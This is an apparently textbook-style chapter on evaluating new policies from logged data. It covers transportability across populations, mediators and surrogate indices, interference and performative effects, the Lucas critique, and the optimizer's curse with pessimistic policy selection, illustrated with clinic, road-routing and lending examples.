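Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect *transportable* if an analyst can calculate it for a new population from experiments in the old one and ordinary records from the new one. In the simplest case the formula is

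$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(a), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $do(a)$ means giving everyone action $a$, $z$ is the severity, and the star marks the new population. At the second clinic, drug B should succeed in 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50 of patients. If drug A succeeds in 50% of both mild and severe cases, B has no advantage at that clinic.

The calculation is a form of importance weighting, with a weight of 1/3 for each mild case in the first clinic's records and 3 for each severe one. It therefore needs overlap too. If the first clinic had treated only mild cases, it would have no success rate for severe ones. Such gaps are common in medicine because trial eligibility rules often exclude a substantial share of the patients doctors later treat, as *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* points out.

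Demographers have reweighted populations like this for a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add a way to work out when the reweighting is valid. For every suspected difference between the populations, they draw an arrow from an extra node, $S$, to whatever differs. In the example, $S$ points at severity. Leaving out an arrow from $S$ to recovery means assuming that equally ill patients respond equally well to B in both clinics.

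Reweighting can also introduce an error. Suppose the two clinics' patients are equally ill, but nurses at the second clinic are stricter and label only 25% of cases as mild. The label has no effect on recovery, so B would succeed in 70% of patients at both clinics, but reweighting by the label would wrongly give 50% for the second. If the second clinic has only ever used drug A, its records look the same whether its patients are sicker or its nurses are stricter, so the analyst has to know from another source which is true.

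Sometimes no formula exists. Suppose the second clinic's patients have a different strain of the infection, and its doctors choose between A and B using an impression of each patient, $U$, that they don't record:

$$S \rightarrow \text{recovery} \leftarrow \text{drug}, \qquad \text{drug} \leftarrow U \rightarrow \text{recovery}$$

The first clinic's lottery doesn't help, because the drugs may work differently against the new strain. The second clinic's own records mix the effect of the drug with the effect of $U$. Suppose 10% of its patients received B and 70% of those recovered. If the other 90% had also received B, all of them might have recovered, or none. The success rate if everyone took B could therefore be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.97, and both extremes fit all the records from both clinics.

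The effect could be calculated if either problem were removed. The first clinic's result would carry over if the strain were the same, and the second clinic's own records would be enough if its doctors had chosen treatments at random. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether the effect can be calculated for any such diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, extend the approach to combining data sets gathered in different ways from different populations, which can sometimes give an answer when no single study does.

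### Predicting the effect of an untried drug

Suppose all three of the clinic's drugs release the same active substance, and patients recover more often if its level in the blood passes a threshold. In the log, 75% of patients who reached that level recovered, compared with 35% of those who didn't. Laboratory work shows that C brings 90% of patients to the level. C's predicted success rate is therefore

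$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.71.$$

The blood level is a *mediator*, a step on the causal path from the drug to the outcome. With the log alone, the value of the policy that gives C in 30% of visits could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.77. Its predicted value is now 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.71 ≈ 0.68.

The prediction needs three assumptions, and the clinic could be wrong about any of them:

- **C affects recovery only through the blood level.** If C also had a side effect that prevented one recovery in ten, its success rate would be 64%, which is worse than B's.
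- **Nothing unrecorded affects both the blood level and recovery.** Robust patients might absorb drugs better and also recover more easily. Suppose this explains half of the 40-point gap in recovery rates. Drug A brings 37.5% of patients to the level and succeeds in 50%, so C would succeed in about 0.50 + 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.375), or 60%.
- **The laboratory figure holds for real patients.** If illness interferes with absorption and only 70% of patients reach the level on C, the prediction falls to 63%.

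The log provides a partial test of this calculation, which predicts a success rate of 50% for A and 70% for B, the drug that brings 87.5% of patients to the level. Both predictions match the log. Because a lottery assigned these drugs, a mismatch would have revealed a second pathway or a hidden factor. But the test can't detect a side effect that only C has.

Such side effects can be fatal. After a heart attack, irregular heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress them. Echt and colleagues (1991) tested the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, enrolling only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. Of the 755 patients who stayed on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

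The clinic doesn't need the assumption about other pathways if another hospital has already run a randomised trial of C and measured recovery at each blood level, because those recovery rates include any side effects. The clinic then only needs to measure the blood levels that C produces in its own patients. Pearl and Bareinboim derive the formula for combining the two sets of measurements when the populations differ only in how the drug affects the mediator.

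### Short-term stand-ins for slow outcomes

Analysts can use the same reasoning to predict long-term outcomes from short-term ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine a trial that recorded the treatment and some short-term outcomes with an older set of records that has the same short-term outcomes and the long-term one. The analyst uses the older records to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in the trial and compares the average prediction, called the *surrogate index*, for treated and untreated people.

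Besides a fair assignment of treatment, the method requires *surrogacy*, meaning that the short-term outcomes capture the treatment's entire effect on the long-term outcome. It also requires *comparability*, meaning that the same short-term outcomes lead to the same long-term outcome in both data sets. These are close to the assumptions behind the prediction for drug C. Athey and colleagues prove that surrogacy and comparability can't be tested with the two data sets.

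The researchers could check the method against a known answer, though, using a randomised trial of a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. The programme's Riverside site raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's later results and used three other sites as the older records.

| Early data used | Early effect taken at face value | Surrogate index |
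|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's early gains faded, so projecting the first six quarters forward would have given an estimate nearly twice its actual benefit. The surrogate index came close to the right figure using the same data. But the researchers knew the actual figure, and an analyst at the time could not have known that three quarters of data were too few and six were enough.

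The comparability assumption failed a direct test. With six quarters of data, people in Riverside had a long-term employment rate about one point lower than people with the same early records elsewhere. This may have done little harm, because a uniform gap shifts the predictions for treated and untreated people equally and so doesn't change the difference between them. It would bias an estimate of the employment rate itself, so it matters more for estimating a policy's value than for comparing policies. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

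Other tests have had mixed results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable, after the first month, from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A study of nine long-running trials in development economics, summarised in *Estimating long term treatment effects*, found that the index understated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. The researchers suggest treating it as a reasonable lower bound. That seems too generous for a single new trial, since ignoring hidden factors leads to overestimates, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024).

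Internet companies have the most experience with this problem, because they want to know the effect of a change over months or years but usually test it for a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Many companies judge the long-term effect by the short-term value of the metric they care about, and this method is often hard to improve on. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

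Short-term results have also clearly failed to predict long-term ones. Facebook removed quality signals, such as penalties for clickbait, from a random group of users' feeds. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then rose above the comparison group's after three months. The experts believe that such reversals are rare and that published work overstates how common they are. However, companies tend to stop bad experiments early, so they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop.

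A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once people optimize for it. If users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a company might send everyone a notification every seven days. This would raise activity on day 7 without changing what made it a good predictor. For this reason and others, the experts prefer surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records. But learning from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as there are short-term measures in the index, and few companies have run that many.

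### Structural models and simulators

A *structural model* describes how people make choices, in terms that also apply to options they have never had. In the early 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues studied how commuters around San Francisco chose between cars and buses, based on factors such as travel time and cost. They then used the same factors to describe BART, a rail system that had not yet opened, and predicted that it would carry 6.3% of commuters. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2001), McFadden admits that his team was lucky to come so close, given the forecast's margin of error.

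Models based on causal knowledge can fail when a change affects something they hold fixed. *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters, 2006) compared the fares that standard models predicted after American airline mergers in the 1980s with the actual fares. The predictions were often wrong, and Peters attributed much of the error to changes in the airlines' costs or pricing behaviour, not to passengers' demand.

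A *simulator* runs a policy step by step in a model of the world. For a board game, the rules are an exact model, and Ge and colleagues cite the Go program AlphaGo as an example. For patients, the model has to come from physiology. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal tests for certain insulin-dosing methods. Its developers later revised it because new studies showed that insulin acts differently when blood sugar is low. Glucose readings from a later clinical trial matched the revised version well.

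Other simulators learn from logs, with the mixed results described earlier: ByteDance's policy trained partly on simulated users did well in a live test, but the model that Gottesman and colleagues fitted to sepsis records was far too optimistic. A simulator fitted to a log knows no more about untried actions than the log does, unless its designers add knowledge from elsewhere. (Simulators of users for language agents are a later subject.)

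### Stated assumptions and testable ones

Pearl and Bareinboim argue that every extrapolation relies on assumptions like these, and that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A diagram at least lets critics point to an arrow they think is missing. In 2018 the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright urged researchers to combine many kinds of evidence instead of relying on randomised trials. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, agreed, but complained that they had overlooked an existing theory of how to combine it.

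In *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), the statistician Andrew Gelman says he finds such problems easier to think about with multilevel models than with diagrams. These models replace a diagram's yes-or-no claim that two places share a mechanism with an estimate of how much an effect varies between places. That estimate requires results from several places, which don't exist for a drug that nobody has taken.

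The more serious objection is that the assumptions are hardest to test where they matter most. The clinic could check its reasoning about blood levels on A and B because it already knew their success rates. Many experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the assumptions behind surrogates learned from ordinary records hold on their platforms, and they concluded that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. Drawing a diagram makes an assumption easier to criticise but no more likely to be true, and Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where populations might differ.

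An analyst can also allow for the assumption being somewhat wrong. Athey and colleagues show how to calculate a range if the treatment's effect through other pathways has a known limit. Suppose C's effects through other pathways could change its success rate by up to five percentage points in either direction. C would then succeed in 66% to 76% of patients, and the policy that includes it would be worth between about 0.67 and 0.70.

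That is enough to prefer the new policy to the old one. C only has to succeed in more than one patient in six for the new policy to be better, so the reasoning about blood levels could be badly wrong without changing the decision. That reasoning can't settle whether to give those patients C or B, because the predicted difference is only one percentage point. A trial would need more than 30,000 patients on each drug to detect that difference reliably.

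## What if the new policy changes the world that the log describes?

Two roads connect a suburb to a city centre. Road A always takes 25 minutes. Road B takes 10 minutes plus 20 times the share of drivers on it. A navigation app has been sending a randomly chosen 10% of drivers down B, so its log contains 25-minute trips on A and 12-minute trips on B. A new AI policy would send everyone down B. Importance weighting, outcome models and doubly robust estimators all predict an average trip of 12 minutes, but with every driver on B the trip takes 30 minutes.

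There is no confounding here, because a lottery chose every route, and each driver had a known chance of getting B.

| Share of drivers on B | Average trip predicted from the log | Actual average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (old policy) | 23.7 minutes | 23.7 minutes |
| 20% | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| 37.5% | 20.1 | 22.2 |
| 75% | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 30.0 |

The predicted trip keeps getting shorter as more drivers move to B, but the actual average is lowest at 37.5%.

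The estimate fails because one driver's trip depends on the routes given to others, which breaks one of the four assumptions from the start. This is called *interference*. A policy can also fail because people respond to it, which researchers call a *performative* effect. If train commuters hear that the app now always uses the short road, some may start driving, and the roads then carry people who were never in the log. Interference happens even if nobody knows the policy has changed, but performative effects usually need time for people, prices or rivals to adjust.

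### Interference within groups

In *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, Hudgens and Halloran (2008) consider vaccination against infectious diseases. They assume that people affect others in their own group, such as a town, but not people in other groups. Their experiment randomly selects which towns get high vaccine coverage, then randomly selects who gets the vaccine within each town.

Suppose such an experiment produced these infection rates:

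| | Towns with 30% vaccinated | Towns with 70% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 8% | 4% |
| Unvaccinated people | 20% | 8% |
| Everyone | 16.4% | 5.2% |

The *direct effect* compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same kind of town. It is 12 percentage points at low coverage and 4 at high coverage. The *indirect effect* compares unvaccinated people in the two kinds of town, and is also 12 points. The *overall effect* compares the averages for everyone in the two kinds of town. It is 11.2 points, and is the most useful figure for choosing a policy.

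An analyst with records from only the 30% towns would reweight their rates of 8% and 20% and predict an infection rate of 11.6% at 70% coverage, more than twice the real rate. Here interference makes the new policy look worse than it is, whereas in the road example it made the policy look better.

The two lotteries show what happens at the coverage levels used in the experiment. For data collected without a group lottery, Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele later proposed weighting each group based on how likely its treatments were.

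### Small changes to the old policy

If all the drivers can affect one another, the analyst can treat a whole day's assignment of drivers to roads as one action. Each day's weight is then a product with one factor per driver, like the products for long sequences of decisions. With 1,000 drivers, if the new policy raises B's share from 10% to 12%, the effective sample size is about one day for every 84 in the log. To evaluate sending everyone down B, the analyst would need a day when the lottery sent all 1,000 drivers there.

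Loomba and Eckles (2026), in *Off-policy causal estimation in networks*, prove that an analyst who assumes nothing about how people affect one another needs weights of this kind. Much smaller weights are enough if the analyst assumes, for example, that only certain people's treatments matter to a given person, or that the effects of different people's treatments add up. The method requires an experiment that treated each person independently with a known probability.

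The bias from a wrong restriction also depends on the size of the policy change. Moving one driver from A to B saves that driver 13 minutes but slows the 10% of drivers already on B by a combined two minutes, so the real saving is 11 minutes. An estimate that ignores interference uses 13, so it overestimates the saving by at least 18%, however small the change is.

An estimate that adds up the separate effects of each driver's route gets the 11 minutes right. Its remaining error shrinks with the square of the change in policy, so halving the change cuts the error to a quarter. Moving from 10% to 12% of drivers on B shortens the average trip by 12.7 seconds. This estimate gives 13.2 seconds, and the one that ignores interference gives 15.6. But for sending everyone down B, this estimate predicts an average trip of 13.8 minutes, when the true average is 30. Staying close to the old policy makes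 the estimate much more accurate, but only if the analyst also allows for interference.

### Markets and queues

Customers in a marketplace affect one another by using up the same supply. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from a problem that Blake and Coey described at eBay. If a new search algorithm leads test users to buy certain items, fewer of those items remain for the comparison group. The test then overstates the algorithm's benefit, partly because it has made the comparison group worse off.

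Suppose a platform has one rental home, vacant two-thirds of the time, and tests a web page that makes visitors slightly more likely to book. Comparing visitors who see the new page with those who see the old one counts every extra booking in full. But a booked home can't take the next customer, so three extra bookings prevent about one later booking. The real gain is two, so the comparison overstates it by 50%. Farias and colleagues' formula implies that the error is larger for busier homes. If the home were vacant only 20% of the time, the estimate would be about five times too high.

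The analyst could instead use the experiment's log to evaluate two policies, one that shows the new page to everyone and one that shows it to no one. The state-based methods described earlier can do this without bias, but Farias and colleagues prove that the variance of any unbiased method can grow exponentially with the number of states, which here depends on the number of homes. The log may contain very few moments when the homes were as full as they would be under the new policy.

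Their own method, called Differences-in-Q's, estimates the long-run value of showing a visitor each page, assuming the experiment continues afterwards. An extra booking therefore counts as a gain minus the later bookings it prevents. The method has a small bias, which shrinks with the square of the page's effect on occupancy. If the new page raised the chance of a booking from 50% to 55%, the error for the single home would fall from about half of the true effect to less than 2% of it.

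The researchers also tested Differences-in-Q's on their own simulator of ride-hailing in Manhattan, with about 300,000 requests a day. They tried three new versions of the rule for choosing between an idle driver and one already carrying passengers, with true effects of +0.5%, −0.9% and −4.6%. Differences-in-Q's had by far the smallest bias and was the only method to get the direction right in all three cases. The others, including the ordinary comparison, missed the gain from the first version, so a company relying on them would have rejected a useful change. No one has confirmed these error sizes in a live marketplace.

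Another way to correct for shared supply is to value each ride request by how much one more request of that kind would add to the platform's total, as *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) does. In simulations using New York taxi trips, the ordinary estimate had an error proportional to the size of the effect, and the new estimate removed nearly all of that error.

Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, assume that other people's treatments matter only through market prices. A lottery within one market then measures the direct effect, but the analyst also needs to know how people respond to prices, which the experiment can measure by making small random changes to them. In the road example, B's travel time corresponds to the price. If the analyst knew that each extra percentage point of drivers adds 0.2 minutes, they could calculate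 the two-minute correction.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

The framework's main idea is to map each policy $\pi$ to $\mathcal{D}(\pi)$, the mix of situations and outcomes that running $\pi$ produces. The log comes from $\mathcal{D}(\mu)$, but the new policy's value is an average over $\mathcal{D}(\pi)$. Importance weights correct for the change in actions, but they don't turn $\mathcal{D}(\mu)$ into $\mathcal{D}(\pi)$.

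Suppose half of a bank's applicants look risky and half look safe, and that when everyone pays the same interest rate, 70% of the risky-looking group and 30% of the safe-looking group default. The bank fits a model to these figures and sets each group's interest rate by its predicted risk. The default rates then move to 74% and 26%. When the bank refits the model, they move to 74.8% and 25.2%, and repeated refitting takes them to 75% and 25%. At that point the model's predictions match the default rates that result from using it, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this a *performatively stable* model.

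A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error on the data it causes, and it may be a different model. In this example it predicts default rates of 83% and 17%, and the actual rates become 77% and 23%. The exaggeration reduces error because it pushes default rates towards 0% and 100%, where defaults are easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and the borrowers may be worse off.

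Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data change when the model changes. The loss is the measure of error that training minimises, $\gamma$ is its minimum curvature, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the bank example, each round cuts the distance to a fifth.

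If these conditions fail, retraining may never settle. Suppose the navigation AI updates its travel times every week and sends everyone down whichever road was faster. The road everyone takes becomes the slower one, so the AI switches back and forth between A and B forever. Given last week's speeds, average travel time is a straight-line function of the share sent to B. Because it has no curvature, the AI minimizes it by sending everyone down one road instead of splitting the traffic.

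If the AI instead moved a few drivers at a time, it would stop at 75% on B, where both roads take 25 minutes. This policy is stable, but it is no better than if B didn't exist and worse than the old policy's 23.7 minutes. The optimal policy sends 37.5% of drivers down B, but B is then faster than A, so an AI that retrains on those trips would keep sending more drivers there.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss has enough curvature and doesn't change too steeply with the data. But this guarantee can be weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems where retraining reliably converges to the stable model, which is the worst model available. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges in more cases if it uses data from earlier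 models as well as the latest one, but the stable model it finds isn't necessarily a good one.

The framework also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. But commuters who have sold their cars are unlikely to return to their old habits just because the app returns to its old policy.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In the 1970s, governments used statistical models of the economy, fitted to past data, to simulate new policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that economists could not compare policies this way, because the relationships in the models depend on people's decisions, which change when the policy changes.

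One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. In his model, sellers who see their prices rise can't tell whether all prices are rising or only demand for their own goods. They guess that the rise is partly due to demand for their goods, so they produce more. Output therefore depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected.

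Suppose output rises half a percent above its trend for each point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. If people expect 2%, output is 1% above trend in years when inflation happens to be 4%. A model fitted to those years would predict the same gain every year from a permanent policy of 4% inflation, but the gain would disappear once people expected 4%.

The size of the response changes too. If general and local price changes are equally variable, sellers attribute half of any surprise to their own market. If a new policy triples the variance of general price changes, sellers attribute only a quarter to their own market, and output responds half as much to the same surprise.

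Lucas accepted that these models made good short-term forecasts, but said this was no evidence that they could evaluate policies. He also rejected the idea that behaviour would change slowly enough for the old relationships to remain useful. For example, if a government announces a temporary tax, people will immediately spend a larger share of what they have left, because they know their income will recover.

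Lucas's argument shows that fitted relationships can change when the policy changes, but how much they change in a given case is an empirical question. He thought economists could forecast the effects of a rule that people know and understand by estimating how behaviour varies with the rule. He saw little hope of forecasting responses to unannounced, one-off decisions.

### Market impact

In trading, a policy changes prices by buying and selling. Suppose past prices show that a share usually rises by 1% after a certain signal. A fund plans to buy $10 million of shares at each signal and sell them after the rise, so based on past prices it would expect a profit of $100,000 each time. But each $1 million that the fund buys pushes the price up by 0.1%, and each $1 million that it sells pushes the price down by the same amount. If the price recovers between the two trades, the fund loses 0.5%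 on average when buying and another 0.5% when selling, which cancels the profit. With $5 million it would make $25,000, and with $20 million it would lose $200,000.

This *market impact* is interference, because the fund's early purchases raise the price of its later ones. Rivals who notice the pattern and buy earlier are responding to the policy itself, and they may remove the 1% rise altogether. A price record from before the fund started trading contains neither effect. (Tests of trading strategies on past prices have other problems, which the section on finance covers.)

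### Randomising whole groups and modelling the response

The navigation company could randomise days instead of drivers, sending 10% of drivers down B on some days and 30% on others. It would then find that B takes 12 minutes at 10% and 16 at 30%, so the average trip at 30% is 22.3 minutes. It wouldn't need to correct for interference, as long as one day's traffic doesn't affect the next. The sample would be much smaller, though, because 100 days with 1,000 drivers a day provide 100 independent records of road conditions instead of 100,000.

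*Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) analyses cluster-randomised experiments as off-policy evaluation. The logging policy assigns clusters to treatment at random, and the target policies are "treat everyone" and "treat no one". Most of the interference has to occur within clusters. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) simulates a ride-hailing company that tests a pricing algorithm by switching between versions over time. Longer periods reduced the bias of the simple comparison between versions, but the bias never fell below 70%, which the researchers attribute to interference between places.

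To predict travel times beyond the tested shares, the company needs a model of how travel time changes with the share of drivers sent to B, like the structural models of commuters described earlier. A straight line through 12 minutes at 10% and 16 at 30% correctly predicts 30 minutes at 100%, but only because this example defines B's travel time as a straight line. Real roads slow down much more sharply as they approach capacity, so on a real road the line would probably be fairly accurate at 40% on B but inaccurate at 100%.

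Neither approach captures how train commuters would respond, because they won't change their habits for a one-day experiment. A company can raise B's share in steps and compare the result of each step with its forecast. At 20%, drivers on B would take 14 minutes instead of the 12 in the log, which is a clear reason to stop and revise the estimate. Slower responses may appear only after the full launch, and by then the railway may have cut its service.

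## Why does the best-scoring policy disappoint, and does caution help?

A team can use one log to score any number of policies, so it will usually score many and launch the one with the highest estimate. That policy tends to do worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Suppose a team scores 100 policies that are all truly worth 0.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low, and the team picks the policy with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average overestimate with this standard error depends only on how many policies the team scores.

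| Policies scored | Average overestimate, in standard errors | Average best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.577 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.625 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.662 |

The proof takes two lines, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let $V_i$ be the true value of policy $i$ and $\hat V_i$ its unbiased estimate. Let $s$ be the policy with the highest estimate and $b$ the policy that is truly best. Since $\hat V_s \ge \hat V_b$ and $V_s \le V_b$,

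$$\hat V_s - V_s \;\ge\; \hat V_b - V_b,$$
$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_s - V_s] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat V_b - V_b] = 0.$$

The last step works because the truly best policy doesn't depend on the log, so its estimate is unbiased.

The proof holds even if the errors are correlated, but correlation usually makes the overestimate smaller. Policies scored on the same log share many of their errors. If the errors in every pair of the 100 estimates had a correlation of 0.75, the average best estimate would be about 0.563 instead of 0.625.

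The overestimate also shrinks when the policies' true values differ. With three policies whose true values are one standard error apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average, a figure Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from their original 0.22. The best policy has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

Andrew Gelman points out in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If all 100 policies are worth 0.5, the team loses nothing by picking any of them. It does lose if it compares the winner with a policy whose value it knows more precisely. If the team knows its existing policy is worth 0.55, at least one of the 100 estimates will almost certainly be higher, so the team will replace its policy with a worse one.

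### The least-tested policy has the noisiest score

Uneven overlap makes the curse worse because it can also change which policy scores best. Suppose the clinic had also tried 20 other drugs on one patient each, and each of these drugs works half the time. At least one of those patients almost certainly recovers, giving that drug an observed success rate of 100%. An analyst who picks the highest rate will choose such a drug over drug B, which succeeded in 70 of 100 patients. Another million records on A and B would not help, because the other drugs would still have only one patient each.

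Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) use an example of this kind in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* to show that a poor action can score highest just because the log contains few records of it.

In a less extreme case, 100 policies are each worth 0.5. Of these, 99 resemble the old policy, and their estimates have a standard error of 0.02. The other policy differs a lot from the old one, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.10. If the errors are independent, this policy gets the highest estimate about 31% of the time, and when it does, its estimate averages about 0.61. Even if it were truly worth 0.45, it would get the highest estimate about 16% of the time.

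### Choosing by the lower bound

Pessimism means choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. Suppose a cautious policy has an estimate of 0.58 with a standard error of 0.02, and a radical one has an estimate of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.10. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, or 0.547 for the cautious policy and 0.496 for the radical one, so a pessimistic evaluator would choose the cautious policy.

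The pessimistic choice isn't always the policy more likely to be better. If these were the only two candidates and the analyst knew nothing else about them, the radical policy would have about a 78% chance of being better. The case for pessimism is that it limits how much the analyst can lose when there are many candidates.

To derive the limit, let $m(\pi)$ be a margin of error for each policy, wide enough that with 95% probability every estimate is within its margin at once. For 100 policies, this takes about 3.5 standard errors. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower bound, and $\pi^*$ the truly best one. Then

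$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - m(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi^*) - m(\pi^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - 2\,m(\pi^*).$$

The first and last steps hold because each estimate is within its margin of the true value, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the best policy's margin, even if the log covers the other policies poorly.

An analyst who picks the policy with the highest estimate gets a weaker guarantee. The loss is at most $m(\pi^*) + m(\hat\pi)$, and since $\hat\pi$ could be any of the candidates, the guarantee depends on the largest margin among them. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove this contrast for sequences of decisions in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. They expect the weaker guarantee to reflect what happens in practice, because most problems have many bad policies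 and few good ones, so a policy that wins by luck is probably bad.

In the clinic with 20 extra drugs, a standard bound for yes-or-no outcomes gives margins of about 0.06 for A, 0.18 for B and 1.84 for a drug tried once. The last margin is wider than the whole outcome scale, so the guarantee for the highest estimate is useless. The pessimistic rule picks B, and the guarantee for B depends only on how many patients received it. This guarantee is still loose, because it allows a loss of 0.37 when the actual loss is zero.

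For sequences, Jin and colleagues subtract a margin at every step while working backwards from the last decision. The loss is then at most

$$2\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[m_t(x_t,a_t)\big],$$

which adds up the margins along the path that the best policy would take. The log doesn't have to cover any other path.

### Penalising variance

When an analyst searches a continuous range of policies, the penalty can be part of the search. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, by Swaminathan and Joachims, does this by choosing the policy that maximises

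$$\hat V(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)/n},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the variance of the clipped, weighted outcomes in the log and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the clinic uses this rule, without clipping, to choose how often to give drug B, and sets $\lambda$ to 1.645. With a typical log of 300 visits, the rule chooses to give B in about 30% of visits, a policy worth 0.56. With 1,000 visits, it chooses to give B every time, which is worth 0.70. More data lets the clinic move further from its past prescribing.

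A margin based on measured variance can fail, however. As shown earlier, if the log contains no patients on B and failures count as −1, plain weighting makes a policy that mostly gives B look nearly perfect. The measured variance is tiny too, so the policy gets a high lower bound. Basing the margin on how often the log contains each action avoids this.

### When caution helps and when it doesn't

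Jin and colleagues prove that, for problems with a certain linear structure, no method has a much better worst case than pessimism. But Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that, for a simple choice among actions, picking the highest estimate or the highest upper bound (optimism) has nearly the same worst case as pessimism. If the log contains the same number of records for every action, all three rules make the same choice.

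Pessimism and optimism differ when the log covers some actions well and others hardly at all. Pessimism will probably find a good action if the log covers at least one good action well. If the log covers only bad actions well, pessimism picks one of those, while optimism picks a better one that the log hardly contains.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the first situation is more common. If an old policy thoroughly tested five of ten actions, chosen at random, their result implies that pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With only two actions, the figure is 50%. These percentages compare upper limits on the loss, not the losses themselves, but the researchers' simulations with 100 actions showed both patterns. Real logs should favour pessimism further, since most organisations try to choose good actions.

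The evidence for sequences of decisions is also mixed. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same limit on the number of records needed for a pessimistic method as for one that uses its fitted model without adjustment.

Buckman and colleagues tested several methods on a small grid world, with logs of 2,000 steps, and on four simple video games, with logs of 500,000 steps each. They varied the logging policy from nearly optimal to random. Taking the data at face value worked well when the logging policy had explored widely, but badly when it was nearly optimal. Pessimistic methods copied a nearly optimal logging policy and improved somewhat on more random ones. In the game Freeway, however, pessimism barely beat copying the logging policy, while the face-value method came close to the best possible score on logs of intermediate randomness.

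The method they used on the games penalised any distance from the old policy, because they knew of no useful way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. This penalty doesn't shrink as the log grows, so the method might not find the best policy even with unlimited data. If the penalty is strong enough, the method just imitates the old policy.

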